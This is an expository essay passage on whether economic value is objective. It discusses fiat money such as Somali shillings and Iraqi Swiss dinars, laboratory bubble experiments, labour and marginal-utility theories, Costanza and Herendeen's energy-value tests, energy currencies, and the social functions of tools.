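The printers could have escaped this limit by adding zeros, because a million-shilling note costs no more to print than a thousand-shilling one, but they feared that the public would refuse it. According to George Mason University's (2012) summary of Luther's doctoral research, the average Somali accepted only denominations issued before 1991. This unwritten convention thus helped limit the money supply, as a central bank would.

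The notes were worth the 3 cents they cost to make, but that cost only limited the supply. It gave nobody a reason to accept them. If Somalis had stopped taking shillings, the printers would not have got their money back. American law, by contrast, keeps others from printing ten-dollar notes, so a note that costs 6.8 cents to produce can keep buying nearly 150 times as much.

### The "Swiss" dinar of northern Iraq

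In Iraq, the value of one currency changed although the number of notes hardly did. In his lecture *The institutions of monetary policy*, Mervyn King (2004), then governor of the Bank of England, described how the country came to have two currencies. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Kurdish north became separate in practice from the territory Saddam Hussein controlled. In May 1993 the central bank in Baghdad withdrew the old 25-dinar note and gave people three weeks to exchange it for a new, poorly printed one. People in the north could not exchange theirs, and they kept using the old notes, which they called Swiss dinars because the printing plates came from Switzerland.

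Iraq's Swiss dinars circulated for ten years without an issuer, a central bank or a legal-tender law. None had been issued since 1989, and they were hard to forge. The official, government-backed notes lost value much faster. The government in Baghdad printed money to cover its deficits, so cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later, and prices rose by about 250 per cent a year. By the time Saddam fell in 2003, one Swiss dinar exchanged for around 300 official ones.

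Scarcity largely explains that rate, but it does not explain the Swiss dinar's rise against the US dollar. A dollar cost about 18 Swiss dinars in May 2002 and about six by the beginning of May 2003. The notes had tripled in value in a year when nobody issued any. King compared their exchange rate with the price of a contract that paid 100 cents if Saddam lost power by the end of June 2003, and found that the two rose together. Later, when traders thought Saddam was less likely to be captured by the end of the year, the Swiss dinar fell. King concluded that people expected the north to remain politically separate from Saddam's regime and a new Iraqi authority to honour the notes. In July 2003 the occupying powers announced that they would exchange each Swiss dinar for 150 official dinars.

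Two prices that move together for a year do not prove that one expectation moved both, and war changed much else in the region. But any other explanation must also show why a fixed stock of paper tripled in value, which puzzled the Kurdish government at the time. The minutes of its October 2002 meeting record that the dollar was stable elsewhere, so the cause had to be local. The case also fits Obstfeld and Rogoff's result that uncertain backing can be enough, because part of the Swiss dinar's value in 2002 came from a law that did not yet exist.

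### Intrinsic value in finance

Shares and bonds seem to escape this dependence on what others will accept, because they pay their owners something. Their "intrinsic value" in the finance sense, which is today's value of those future payments, comes from this formula:

V = C₁ ÷ (1 + r) + C₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + Cₙ ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

C₁ is the payment expected after one year, C₂ the payment after two, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the investor could get on something equally risky. Suppose an asset pays $10 at the end of each of the next three years and then expires. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the payments are worth $9.52, $9.07 and $8.64 today, for a total of $27.23. If the discount rate rises to 10 per cent, the asset is worth $24.87, although its payments haven't changed.

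An investor who finds the asset on sale for $20 can reasonably call it cheap, but every C in the formula is a sum of money. If dollars stopped buying anything, the calculation would still give $27.23, and the owner could do nothing with the money. The payments also depend on law, since a shareholder or lender has only a claim that courts will enforce. Kreitner notes that someone who buys a cow as an investment can still drink the milk if the legal system collapses, while the owner of a debt that no one will enforce has nothing.

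The formula gives the painted pebble a value of zero at any discount rate, because the pebble pays nothing. Hornstein and Krusell describe valued fiat money as an asset bubble, meaning its price exceeds what its payments justify. The islanders who give five loaves for a pebble are better off than those who refuse, even though the word "bubble" usually suggests foolishness.

### Traders who knew what a share would pay

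Outside a laboratory, nobody knows exactly what a company will pay out, so it is hard to show that a share's price has departed from its intrinsic value. Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, avoided this problem by creating their own share. Each participant started with some cash and some shares and could trade over 15 periods (30 in some sessions). Each share paid a dividend at the end of every period, drawn at random from a distribution all the participants knew, and was worth nothing after the last period. The experimenters paid participants their final holdings in real money.

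Porter and Smith's *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* describes a typical session in which a share paid an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 periods. A share was therefore worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 at the start, $1.20 with five periods left, and 24 cents in the last. Before each period, the experimenters calculated this value and told it to all the participants. If common knowledge of the dividends were enough to fix the price, the price should have fallen by 24 cents each period.

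In 14 of the 22 experiments that Williams and colleagues describe, the share price rose far above the share's intrinsic value and then crashed. Porter and Smith report that among inexperienced traders, prices typically reached two to three times the intrinsic value, and the boom lasted for ten or eleven of the 15 periods. The traders all knew what dividends to expect, but not what other traders would do. Someone who pays $2.50 for a share with $1.20 of expected dividends left may understand the dividends and still buy, because they will make a profit if somebody else pays $2.80 in the next period.

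Porter and Smith review 72 experiments, including the original ones. The later experiments ruled out several simpler explanations for the bubbles. Replacing the random dividend with a fixed one did not significantly reduce the bubbles, so uncertainty about the payments was not the main cause. Business owners, corporate executives and professional dealers did no better than students on their first attempt. In one version, three graduate students who had read the original study were allowed to sell shares they did not own, which let them bet on a fall. First-time traders bought so heavily that the graduate students had reached their selling limit by period 11, and the buying continued after that. The graduate students did better against people who had played once before.

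Experience had the clearest effect. Groups that had been through two such markets together traded close to the intrinsic value, although *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, a later experimental paper, concludes that experienced traders can still produce bubbles. These were small markets in an unusual share that lost value on a fixed schedule and then expired, so the results don't show how often stock markets misprice shares. They do show that people can agree on what an asset will pay and still trade it at a different price. The price eventually fell because traders knew which period was the last, but the island's pebbles have no end date.

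### When prices change what they measure

The experimenters fixed the dividends in advance, so the traders could not change them. Outside the laboratory, a price can change the payments it is supposed to reflect. Suppose a company needs $10 million to build a factory. If its shares trade at $10, it can sell a million new ones to raise the money. If they trade at $2, it has to sell five million, and the existing owners may drop the plan because they would give up too much of the company. The company then never earns the factory's profits, and the low share price has helped cause the low dividends that seem to justify it.

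Exchange rates can work in the same way. In 1998 Brazil's central bank was letting its currency fall only at a controlled pace, while traders expected a bigger drop. To defend the policy, the bank raised interest rates in September from 20 to 40 per cent a year. King recounts that the currency's price for future delivery promptly fell, because traders judged that no government could keep rates so high and win re-election. Brazil gave up the policy in January 1999. The traders' forecast was right, but their bets against the currency had also made the policy more expensive to keep, so it is hard to say how much they caused the outcome and how much they merely foresaw it.

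Money itself is subject to this kind of feedback. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Value of Nothing*, describes how a government that cannot pay its bills from taxes or borrowing prints money instead. People who see this coming raise their prices, so the government has to print more to buy the same things, which justifies the higher prices. Expectations alone were enough to destroy the pebble's value on the island with two loaves in old age, whereas in Kling's account expectations and money printing reinforce each other.

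### Bitcoin

A bitcoin pays no interest or dividend, so its intrinsic value in the finance sense is zero. The same is true of a ten-dollar note, which weakens the argument some critics make that bitcoin's price must therefore fall to zero. Kling calls the value of both a "consensual hallucination" but considers the dollar's more solid, because far more people have built their habits around it. "Hallucination" is the wrong word for either, because a hallucination is a false perception, and someone who expects a shop to take dollars is nearly always right.

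The dollar and bitcoin differ more in what happens if people lose confidence in them. Anyone who owes American taxes needs dollars whatever other people think of the currency, and Uneasy Money points out that privately issued cryptocurrencies lack this support. Obstfeld and Rogoff draw the same contrast with bitcoin, arguing that some form of government support distinguishes official money from private money. Bitcoin's early growth counts against the idea that only a state can launch a currency with no other use. But bitcoin has no tax requirement or redemption promise behind it, so the model does not rule out an outcome in which nobody accepts it.

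Bitcoin's defenders often reply that bitcoins are scarce. The software limits how many can exist, so nobody can flood the market as the Somali printers did, at least while users keep running the same rules. That limit protects holders against one way of losing their money, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to want a bitcoin. The painted pebbles were just as scarce on the island where they bought nothing.

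## Can labour, energy or a basket of goods measure value objectively?

Five loaves take the same work to bake whether a painted pebble buys all of them or none. Many thinkers have hoped to measure value by the work needed to produce things, so that it would not depend on expectations. Adam Smith imagined a nation of hunters who usually need twice as much labour to kill a beaver as to kill a deer, and he concluded that one beaver should exchange for two deer. If a beaver bought three deer, hunters who wanted deer would do better to catch beavers and trade them, and the extra beavers would bring the price back down. This happens without anyone judging what a beaver is really worth, but the hunters must be free to switch prey and must respect one another's property.

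### Ricardo and the cost of waiting

David Ricardo extended this reasoning to an economy with tools and employers in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He held that the exchange value of most goods depends on the relative amounts of labour needed to produce them, not on the wages workers receive. This includes the labour of making tools. If a trap takes a hundred hours to build and catches fifty beavers before it wears out, it adds two hours to the labour needed for each beaver. Ricardo exempted rare statues, old coins and wines from a few small vineyards, because no amount of labour can increase their supply.

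Another exception was harder to set aside. Suppose one employer spends £1,000 on labour this year and £1,000 next year, and sells the finished goods at the end of the second year. A competitor spends £2,000 on labour this year and sells at the end of it. If profits are 10 per cent a year, the competitor's goods must sell for £2,200. The first employer has to earn a profit on the first year's spending twice over, so those goods must sell for £2,310:

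(£1,000 × 1.1 + £1,000) × 1.1 = £2,310.

The two lots of goods took the same labour but have different prices. Ricardo thought that changes in profits could shift relative prices by at most 6 or 7 per cent, and the economist George Stigler later called his view a 93 per cent labour theory of value. The part that labour does not explain, though small, matters to the search for an objective measure because it depends on the rate of profit, which exists only where some people own capital and others work for them or borrow from them.

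### Marx and the slow weaver

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx measured a good's value by its socially necessary labour time, which he defined as the time needed to make it under a society's normal conditions of production, with the average skill and intensity of work. He didn't count the hours each worker actually spent, because a slow worker's cloth would then be worth more than a fast worker's.

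Suppose that weaving a bolt of cloth normally takes ten hours. A slow weaver needs fifteen and a fast one needs six, but their bolts are alike and each contains ten hours of socially necessary labour. If each hour of such labour adds $10 to a bolt's price, then ignoring the cost of yarn, both bolts sell for $100. The slow weaver earns $6.67 an hour and the fast one $16.67. If other workshops then install power looms and five hours become normal, both bolts fall to $50, although neither weaver has changed anything. Marx used a similar example. He supposed that power looms in England had halved the time needed to weave cloth, so that an hour of a hand-loom weaver's work afterwards counted as only half an hour of socially necessary labour.

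A stopwatch can measure how long a slow weaver works, but how much of that time counts towards the cloth's value depends on the looms other people use and how hard they usually work. When half the cloth comes from hand looms and half from power looms, it is unclear which conditions are normal. The amount of labour that counts also depends partly on how much linen other people want. Marx wrote that if weavers together produce more linen than the market will take at the usual price, the result is the same as if each had spent more time than was necessary.

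A labour measure of value must also account for differences in skill. Marx treated an hour of skilled work as several hours of simple work and held that a social process fixes the rate without the producers' knowledge. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk objected in 1896 that this is circular. If a sculptor's day counts as five days of stone-breaking, the evidence is that the market pays five times as much for the sculptor's product, and that price is what the theory was supposed to explain. A defender can try to derive the rate from training time, but this works better for an apprenticeship of known length than for a rare talent.

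Marx himself insisted that value is social and contains no matter, and he criticised people who mistake it for a natural property of goods. But the historian of economic thought Philip Mirowski, in *More Heat than Light* (1989), finds two incompatible accounts of value in Marx. In the first, labour crystallises in a good during production and stays there, while in the second, a good's value depends on the labour needed to make it now. Only the second can explain why cloth that has already been woven loses half its value when other weavers adopt the power loom.

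Labour time is therefore objective in the sense that economists could, with enough information, be right or wrong about it. But it does not measure value independently of social arrangements, because how much labour is "necessary" depends on many of them.

### Water, diamonds and wasted work

In 1871 William Stanley Jevons in England and Carl Menger in Austria independently published a different explanation of exchange value. It also solved Smith's puzzle about why water costs so much less than diamonds.

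A household that gets five buckets of water a day might use the first for drinking, the second for cooking, the third for washing, the fourth for laundry and the fifth for watering flowers. If one bucket spills, the household still has water to drink and stops watering the flowers, so a bucket is worth only as much to it as watering the flowers is. If it had only one bucket, the same amount of water would be worth almost anything it owned. Diamonds are so scarce that one more still meets a strong want.

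Economists call the satisfaction from one more unit of a good its marginal utility. Someone who can buy both goods in small amounts, and who spends money to the best advantage, will buy them until

marginal utility of water ÷ price of water = marginal utility of diamonds ÷ price of diamonds.

If the last dollar spent on water brought more satisfaction than the last dollar spent on diamonds, a buyer would gain by moving a dollar from diamonds to water. The buyer stops when the two are equal. If a diamond then costs a million times as much as a bucket of water, the last diamond adds a million times as much satisfaction as the *last* bucket. All the water together can still be worth far more to the buyer than all the diamonds.

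On this theory, past labour does not in itself give a good value. Menger wrote that a diamond's value is the same whether somebody found it by accident or spent a thousand days digging for it. If a printer spends a hundred hours on calendars for a year that is already over, the calendars are worth no more than waste paper. Jevons gave the example of the Thames Tunnel, which took a vast amount of labour but whose value depended on how many people found it useful.

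The calendar example refutes only a crude labour theory. Ricardo had already said that a good must be useful to have exchange value, and Marx that labour spent on a useless thing does not count. The marginalists' more serious objection is that a good's value explains the labour spent on it. Richard Whately, an economist and archbishop, remarked in 1832 that people dive for pearls because pearls fetch a high price, not the other way round. If pearls went out of fashion, diving for them would be as hard as before, but the divers would find other work.

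Costs still affect prices through supply. If diamonds became as easy to find as gravel, people would have so many that one more would hardly matter. Jevons himself held that cost of production affects supply, supply affects marginal utility, and marginal utility determines value. Alfred Marshall, who combined the two approaches in 1890, compared arguing over whether utility or cost governs value to arguing over which blade of a pair of scissors cuts the paper. The price of a good that competing firms can make in any quantity tends towards its cost of production over time, so labour theories can predict many prices fairly well, but only while enough people want the goods at those prices.

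In the marginalist account, use value depends less on society and more on the user. A castaway with five buckets could rank their uses without anyone else's agreement, but the price of a bucket in a town depends on what everyone wants and how much each person can afford to pay.

### Why some ecologists turned to energy

Another weakness of labour as a foundation for value is that people have to produce it. Workers need food, houses and schooling, so labour depends on other goods just as those goods depend on labour. The chemist Frederick Soddy and the ecologist H. T. Odum thought energy was more promising. Odum's student Robert Costanza gives the reasons in *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*. Every production process needs energy, and nothing can replace the ability to do work. Energy is also almost the only thing the Earth takes in from outside, so land, labour and capital all depend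 on a supply of energy that none of them creates.

An input can be necessary for all production without being the source of value. Nearly every industry uses steel, directly or through its suppliers, and an economist could calculate the "embodied steel" in a haircut. The economist John Roemer made this kind of point against Marx's choice of labour. An energy theorist can answer that the economy produces steel, whereas sunlight and fossil fuel come from outside it. That makes energy physically different from steel, but the theorist must still connect this difference to what people will pay.

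Embodied energy is all the energy used, directly and indirectly, to produce a good. Calculating it is complicated because industries buy from one another. A coal mine needs steel and a steelworks needs coal, so each figure depends on the other. Both can be found by writing one equation for each industry and solving all the equations together.

Suppose a mine takes 1,000 units of energy from the ground, buys $20 of steel and sells $100 of coal. A steelworks buys $40 of coal and sells $100 of steel. If *c* and *s* are the units of energy embodied in a dollar's worth of coal and steel, then

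100*c* = 1,000 + 20*s*

100*s* = 40*c*.

These give about 10.9 units for a dollar of coal and 4.3 for a dollar of steel. If energy determined prices, a dollar of any good should embody the same amount of energy, but here a dollar of coal embodies about two and a half times as much as a dollar of steel.

The sum so far leaves out the workers. Suppose each firm also pays $50 in wages, and the workers' households spend their combined $100 on $50 of coal and $30 of steel and save the rest. Households can then enter the calculation as an industry that consumes goods and produces labour. With *h* for the energy embodied in a dollar of labour, the equations become

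100*c* = 1,000 + 20*s* + 50*h*

100*s* = 40*c* + 50*h*

100*h* = 50*c* + 30*s*.

Now a dollar of coal embodies 20.7 units, a dollar of steel 15.9 and a dollar of labour 15.1. The figures are much closer together, although the firms burn the same fuel as before.

### The test on 87 industries

Costanza and Robert Herendeen carried out this calculation for 1963, 1967 and 1972 in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (1984). Costanza had reported a close match between energy and dollars in 1980, and Herendeen had challenged it the following year, so the paper was partly an attempt to settle their dispute. They divided the economy into 87 sectors, including households and government. They assigned labour to each industry in proportion to what it paid its employees, and government services in proportion to its business taxes. They counted energy from fossil fuels, hydroelectric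 dams and nuclear plants, but not direct inputs from the environment, such as the sunlight that grows crops.

They then compared the energy embodied in each sector's inputs with the dollar value of its output. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Over the 85 sectors other than households and government, R² was 0.858 in 1963, 0.866 in 1967 and 0.851 in 1972. When they kept labour outside the system, the 1967 figure was 0.394. Adding households and government as two further data points raised R² to about 0.98, but those sectors are so much larger than the rest that they can dominate the result.

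The fit also depended on where they assumed energy enters the economy. The figures above assign fuel to the industries that finally burn it. If all of it instead enters through coal mines, oil and gas wells, refineries and utilities, R² falls to about 0.25, and it rises back to between 0.87 and 0.89 only if those five energy sectors are dropped from the comparison. Costanza and Herendeen defend the first method by comparing the energy industries to a railway. Economists do not count a railway's cargo as an input to the railway, because its product is transport. Costanza and Herendeen argue that a coal company, similarly, mostly provides the service of moving energy from nature to its customers.

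R² can be misleadingly high for a result of this kind, because big industries have more of everything. The variation between sectors in energy per dollar is a better guide. In 1967 its standard deviation was 64 per cent of the average, even with households and government included. A dollar of paving materials embodied about 530,000 British thermal units (Btu), and a dollar of real estate about 31,000, a seventeenfold difference. Much of a tenant's rent pays for location, which takes no energy to produce.

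### Double counting and the charge of an artefact

Critics raised two technical objections. The economist David Huettner argued in 1982 that treating households as producers counts energy twice, because it counts the petrol in a worker's car once as consumption and again as part of whatever the worker makes. Costanza replied that year, and Costanza and Herendeen consider the matter closed. The small economy above shows why at least the totals avoid double counting. Once households are inside the system, their purchases are no longer final output, leaving only the $10 of coal and $50 of steel that nobody in the model uses up. These embody 10 × 20.7 + 50 × 15.9 = 1,002 units, which matches the original 1,000 apart from rounding. The arithmetic does not settle whether it is right to treat people's consumption as an input to their labour, since a family does not usually think of a Sunday drive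 to the beach as part of producing Monday's work.

Herendeen himself raised the other objection. Every industry pays wages, which typically make up 30 to 50 per cent of its costs. Adding any large labour input to every industry might have brought their energy figures closer together, as it did in the example with coal and steel. If so, the match would be a mathematical artefact, and we could learn nothing about the economy from it.

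As a test, Costanza and Herendeen replaced the real 1967 pattern of labour inputs with invented ones. In the "mirror image" pattern, they gave any industry with an above-average labour share a share equally far below average.

| Labour input assigned to each industry | R² | Variation in energy per dollar, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 1.02 |
| Actual | 0.866 | 0.64 |
| Proportional to value added (wages, taxes and profits) | 0.832 | 0.65 |
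| Proportional to total inputs | 0.457 | 0.97 |
| Mirror image of actual | 0.013 | 1.22 |

The mirror image, which swapped well-paid and badly paid industries but left their fuel use unchanged, almost eliminated the correlation between energy and value. Assigning labour in proportion to total inputs hardly improved the correlation. These results are good evidence against the claim that adding any large labour input must produce a close match, though Costanza and Herendeen concede that they could not prove the general point mathematically and relied on such trials. The trials also show how much the correlation depends on the actual pattern of wages.

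### Energy figures made from dollars

The most serious difficulty for an energy theory of value is that economists record what industries buy from each other mainly in dollars. Costanza and Herendeen used tables in constant 1972 dollars, so their method assigns embodied energy to buyers in proportion to their spending. If a carmaker pays $1 million for a thousand tonnes of steel and a shipyard pays $800,000 for the same quantity from the same furnace, the method assigns 25 per cent more embodied energy to the carmaker's purchase.

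The consequences are larger for labour. In 1967 a dollar of labour embodied about 80,000 Btu, whoever earned it. A surgeon's $40,000 salary therefore counted as 3.2 billion Btu and a nurse's $5,000 salary as 400 million, even if both burned the same amount of oil. The difference in pay partly reflects medical licensing, bargaining power and custom, so the method converts the effects of these into energy before comparing the energy with prices.

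It does not follow that the exercise is empty. The fuel figures are physical measurements, and nothing in the arithmetic forced industries to use fuel in the pattern they did. But a short calculation reveals what the close match consists of. An industry's sales equal its purchases (including labour and government services) plus what is left for the owners of its property. Suppose that in every industry the fuel it burns is *k* times this property income. Then assigning *k* units of energy to every dollar balances every equation at once:

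*k* × property income + *k* × purchases = *k* × sales.

Herendeen had proved in 1981 that energy per dollar is constant if and only if this condition holds. In their joint paper, he and Costanza attribute their result to a fairly high correlation between property income and fuel use. Their finding is therefore that industries which earn more for the owners of capital also tend to burn more fuel. A likely reason is that machines both burn fuel and earn income for their owners. It would be strange to infer from this pattern in the American economy of the 1960s that energy makes goods valuable.

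A stronger test would calculate embodied energy from physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel and hours of work, and check whether it predicts prices that were not used in the calculation. Costanza and Herendeen limit their claim to large groups of goods and say that it need not hold for individual transactions. They compare it to the gas laws, which describe the behaviour of many molecules together but not of a single one.

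Costanza later wrote that "energy cost" is a more accurate term than "energy value", because energy and labour theories concern relative costs of production. He expects cost and price to converge in markets that work well, but he does not regard either embodied energy or national income as a full measure of what contributes to human well-being. His teacher Odum, by contrast, had objected that embodied energy was the true value and that money left out too much to correlate with it.

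### Poisonous mushrooms

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen helped bring thermodynamics into economics, but he rejected an energy theory of value. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), he argued that the economy depends on low entropy, which roughly means energy and matter in a concentrated, orderly form that people can use. Coal has low entropy, while the ash and warm air left after burning it have high entropy. But he held that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for usefulness. Poisonous mushrooms, for example, also have low entropy but are not useful as food. He considered the real product of the economy to be the enjoyment of life, which can't be measured in joules.

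In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979) he added that matter degrades as well as energy. Tyres and coins wear away with use, and in practice no amount of energy could recover all the scattered particles. An account kept only in energy therefore leaves out a real physical loss. Adding materials to the account might answer this second argument. The mushroom example is a bigger problem, because to judge a mushroom's value, a physicist who knew all its physical properties would still need to know who was going to eat it.

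Mirowski's criticism is historical and applies to both sides of the dispute. In *More Heat than Light* he argues that the marginalists had themselves copied the physics of their day, putting utility where physicists had potential energy. The physics relied on a conservation law, under which energy changes form but its total stays the same. Economists had no reason to think that utility and spending add up to a constant. In Mirowski's view, people set up and maintain the constants that make economic calculation possible, above all the unit of money.

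His objection also applies to the word "embodied". Most of the energy used to make a steel beam left the steelworks as waste heat. Two identical beams can have taken different amounts of energy to make, if one came from an old furnace and the other from an efficient one. No measurement of the beams will reveal the difference, and a builder will pay the same price for both.

### Ricardo's unchanging measure

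Even if no physical quantity creates value, one might serve as a fixed unit for expressing it. If an ounce of gold buys half as much cloth as it did last year, either cloth has become harder to make or gold has become easier to mine, and a merchant cannot tell which from the price alone. Ricardo therefore wanted a commodity that always took the same labour to produce, so that any change in another good's price, measured in that commodity, would come from a change in the other good. He knew of none, and he saw that even such a commodity would not fully solve the problem.

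His own numbers show why. At a profit rate of 10 per cent, the goods that take two years sell for £2,310 and those that take one year for £2,200. Both took the same labour, so the whole 5 per cent difference in price comes from waiting. If profits fall to 5 per cent, the prices become £2,152.50 and £2,100, and the difference shrinks to 2.5 per cent. Someone who measures value in the one-year good will report that the two-year good has become cheaper, while someone who measures it in the two-year good will report that the one-year good has become more expensive. Neither has made a mistake, even though the labour needed for each good is unchanged. Ricardo settled for gold as a tolerable compromise because he assumed its production fell between the extremes, and he was still writing about the problem in the weeks before his death in 1823.

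Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, found a partial solution in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960). He constructed a bundle of goods in the same proportions as the goods used to produce it. When wages rise and profits fall, the value of the bundle and the value of its inputs change by the same proportion, so the bundle can measure how other prices respond. But the right proportions depend on the production techniques in use, so each new technique requires a new bundle.

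### Nash's Ideal Money

The mathematician John Nash proposed a more practical standard. In *Ideal Money* (2002), he regretted that people find it hard to reason about money as they would about a technology such as radio, which can be more or less efficient. He wanted a currency whose value lenders could rely on for decades, and suggested using an index of the prices of internationally traded industrial materials, such as copper, as the standard. An authority would manage the currency so that the price of this basket of materials stayed steady or changed at a known rate.

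Someone has to choose the basket, and the choice affects the answer. Suppose copper rises from $10 to $12 a kilogram and rubber falls from $2 to $1.60. A basket of 5 kilograms of copper and 25 of rubber costs $100 both before and after, so a currency tied to it has kept its value. A basket of 8 kilograms of copper and 10 of rubber goes from $100 to $112, so by that standard the same currency has lost more than a tenth of its purchasing power. Statisticians can defend one basket over another by studying what industry uses, but they still have to decide whose purchases should count. A basket of materials would also miss gains such as the fall in the cost of light, much of which came from better lamps.

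Nash expected the index to need regular adjustment as trade changed, and mentioned that the discovery of a miraculous energy source could upset it. He also foresaw that politicians might tamper with the standard, and hoped that good arrangements would make this as unlikely as tampering with the metre or the kilogram. The metre also depends on an agreement, and it is still very useful to builders. A currency with a reliable value would likewise do much for people who save or lend. However, it would keep constant only the price of a chosen collection of goods. How much those goods matter would still vary between people, since an electrician may need copper that a shepherd has no use for.

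### Energy as currency

The Technocrats, an American movement that flourished briefly during the Great Depression, wanted to replace money with energy. Under the plan in their *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), engineers would calculate the energy available for producing consumer goods and give every adult an equal share of it in energy certificates. The price of each good would be the amount of energy used to produce it. A certificate would bear its owner's name and expire after a set period, so nobody could save it, lend it or give it away.

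Meters could measure how much energy it took to make a pair of shoes. The rest of the plan was a set of rules that determined who got a certificate, made the shares equal and set when the units expired. Prices based on energy would also have failed to reflect demand. A flat overlooking the sea takes about as much energy to build as the same flat beside a motorway, so both would cost the same number of units, but far more people would ask for the first. Officials would then have to hold a lottery or keep a waiting list. In a market, the sea view would raise the price, and that increase would not correspond to any energy used.

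Elon Musk revived the idea in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. РИА Новости's *Маск заявил, что традиционные деньги в будущем потеряют значение* (2026) reports Musk as saying that ordinary money would cease to matter, and that currency would still exist but would be measured in physical terms such as power, mass and energy. The interview was for the first episode of Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*, due on 20 October 2026 (The News International, *Elon Musk to share key message on solving US national debt*, 2026). Musk had said something similar to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. In what appears to be that conversation, as reported by longportapp.cn, he predicted that future AI would not use human currency and would care only about "wattage and tonnage". This is a weaker claim, because AI could prioritise electricity without anyone using it as money.

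Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems not to have been responding to the plan for an energy currency when he said that money would still matter, although news reports have presented him as rejecting the plan. Lenta.ru's *С Маском не согласились по поводу потери деньгами значимости* (2026) set his disagreement beside the Isaacson interview on 21 October, but the remarks match ones he had made almost three months earlier. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that on 30 July a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked whether Musk was right that AI would create such abundance that money would not matter in ten years. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026) quotes him as replying, "I think money will still matter in ten years." He added that the technology would not magically fix inequality, and that the concentration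 of wealth and power was among his greatest worries.

According to Fortune (2026), Musk expects money to become irrelevant because robots will make goods and services faster than the money supply grows, causing deflation. But deflation alone would not make money irrelevant. If output rises tenfold while people have the same number of dollars and spend them as often, prices fall to about a tenth and each dollar buys about ten times as much. Money would become irrelevant only if people no longer had to give up one thing to get another. That might become true of shoes, but it is hard to see how it could be true of the flats by the sea or votes on a company's board, and Altman's worry about power concerns things of this kind.

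A more plausible version of Musk's idea assumes that robots do all the work and can build more robots. The main remaining costs might then be energy and raw materials. Competition would bring the prices of manufactured goods into line with the energy needed to make them, for the same reason that it brought the price of beavers into line with the labour needed to hunt them. Energy would then be a convenient unit of account. As with Ricardo's theory, the rule would not hold for land, rare objects or anything that nobody wanted.

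### What a kilowatt-hour is worth

Musk's list also mixes units that measure different things. A kilowatt measures power, the rate at which energy flows, and a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy. A one-kilowatt heater uses ten kilowatt-hours in ten hours. A currency needs an amount that people can hold and hand over, so it would have to use something like the kilowatt-hour. Mass is a worse candidate, because a tonne of sand has the same mass as a tonne of insulin but is worth far less.

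A kilowatt-hour is always 3.6 million joules, and no central bank can inflate it. A note that a power company would always redeem for one kilowatt-hour would therefore have a fixed physical backing, much as a gold certificate once did. But its purchasing power would move with the price of electricity, because the value of the same amount of energy depends on people and their circumstances. On a sunny, windy afternoon, generators in some countries pay customers to take surplus power. On a still winter night, the same amount can be expensive, and to a patient whose ventilator is running on its last battery, it is worth far more than the market price.

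Physicists do not treat all kilowatt-hours as equal, because some can do more work than others. A bath of 200 litres at 38°C, in a room at 20°C, holds about four kilowatt-hours more heat than it would at room temperature. Because the water is only slightly warmer than the room, even an ideal engine could turn only about 0.12 kilowatt-hours of that heat into work, enough to charge a few phones. This is why energy theorists such as Costanza count available energy, the part that can do work. Yet someone who has just come in from the snow wants the bath for its warmth, and would value it more than a few charged phones even though the available energy is the same.

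## Does the usefulness of a tool depend on society?

A tool's value, like that of a kilowatt-hour, depends on what someone needs it for. But a tool also seems to have a purpose, which energy does not. An axe is for chopping wood even when nobody nearby wants wood chopped. Asking whether an axe is useful therefore means asking what it can physically do, what it is for, and whether anyone benefits from its use.

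An axe can split a log because steel is harder than wood and a thin edge concentrates the force of the swing. This would be true even on an island where nobody had heard of axes. What a tool is for can differ from what it can do. A blunt axe is still for splitting logs, even though it can't split them. A flake of flint that frost has broken off a cliff can cut skin, but it isn't for anything. A tool can also do what it is for without benefiting anyone, as when a thumbscrew injures its victim.

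An artefact's function is what it is for. Many everyday names refer to functions, and *Produced to Use*, a paper on the nature of artefacts, gives "screwdriver" and "paperclip" as examples. But a physicist could list the position of every atom in a blunt axe without finding anything wrong with it. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues from such cases that functions are not just physical properties, because a function sets a standard that an object can fail to meet. Heyndels does not think this refutes philosophers who hope to reduce functions to physics, but they would still have to explain in physical terms what makes an axe bad.

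### Where a tool gets its function

On a view like Searle's, people assign functions to objects, so someone who knocks in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel that function there and then.

Ruth Millikan defines a thing's function by its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had young with hearts. On her account, a tool's function is likewise whatever earlier tools of its kind did that explains why people made more of them.

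In Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's account, a tool's designer works out a use plan, a series of steps a user can follow to reach a goal. The plan for a screwdriver is to fit the tip into the slot of a screw, press and turn. The screwdriver's function is the capacity that this plan relies on, provided the designer has good reason to think the plan will work and passes it on to users.

Beth Preston gives more weight to what people do with things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains that she allows a tool two kinds of function. Its proper function comes from its history of copying, as in Millikan's account, and its system function is the part it plays in a larger arrangement. A plate's proper function is to serve food, but it can also have the system function of catching water under a plant pot. Preston denies that purposes come before tools, because people learn to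 want plates by living among people who use them.

### A paint tin, a failed prototype and a forgotten tool

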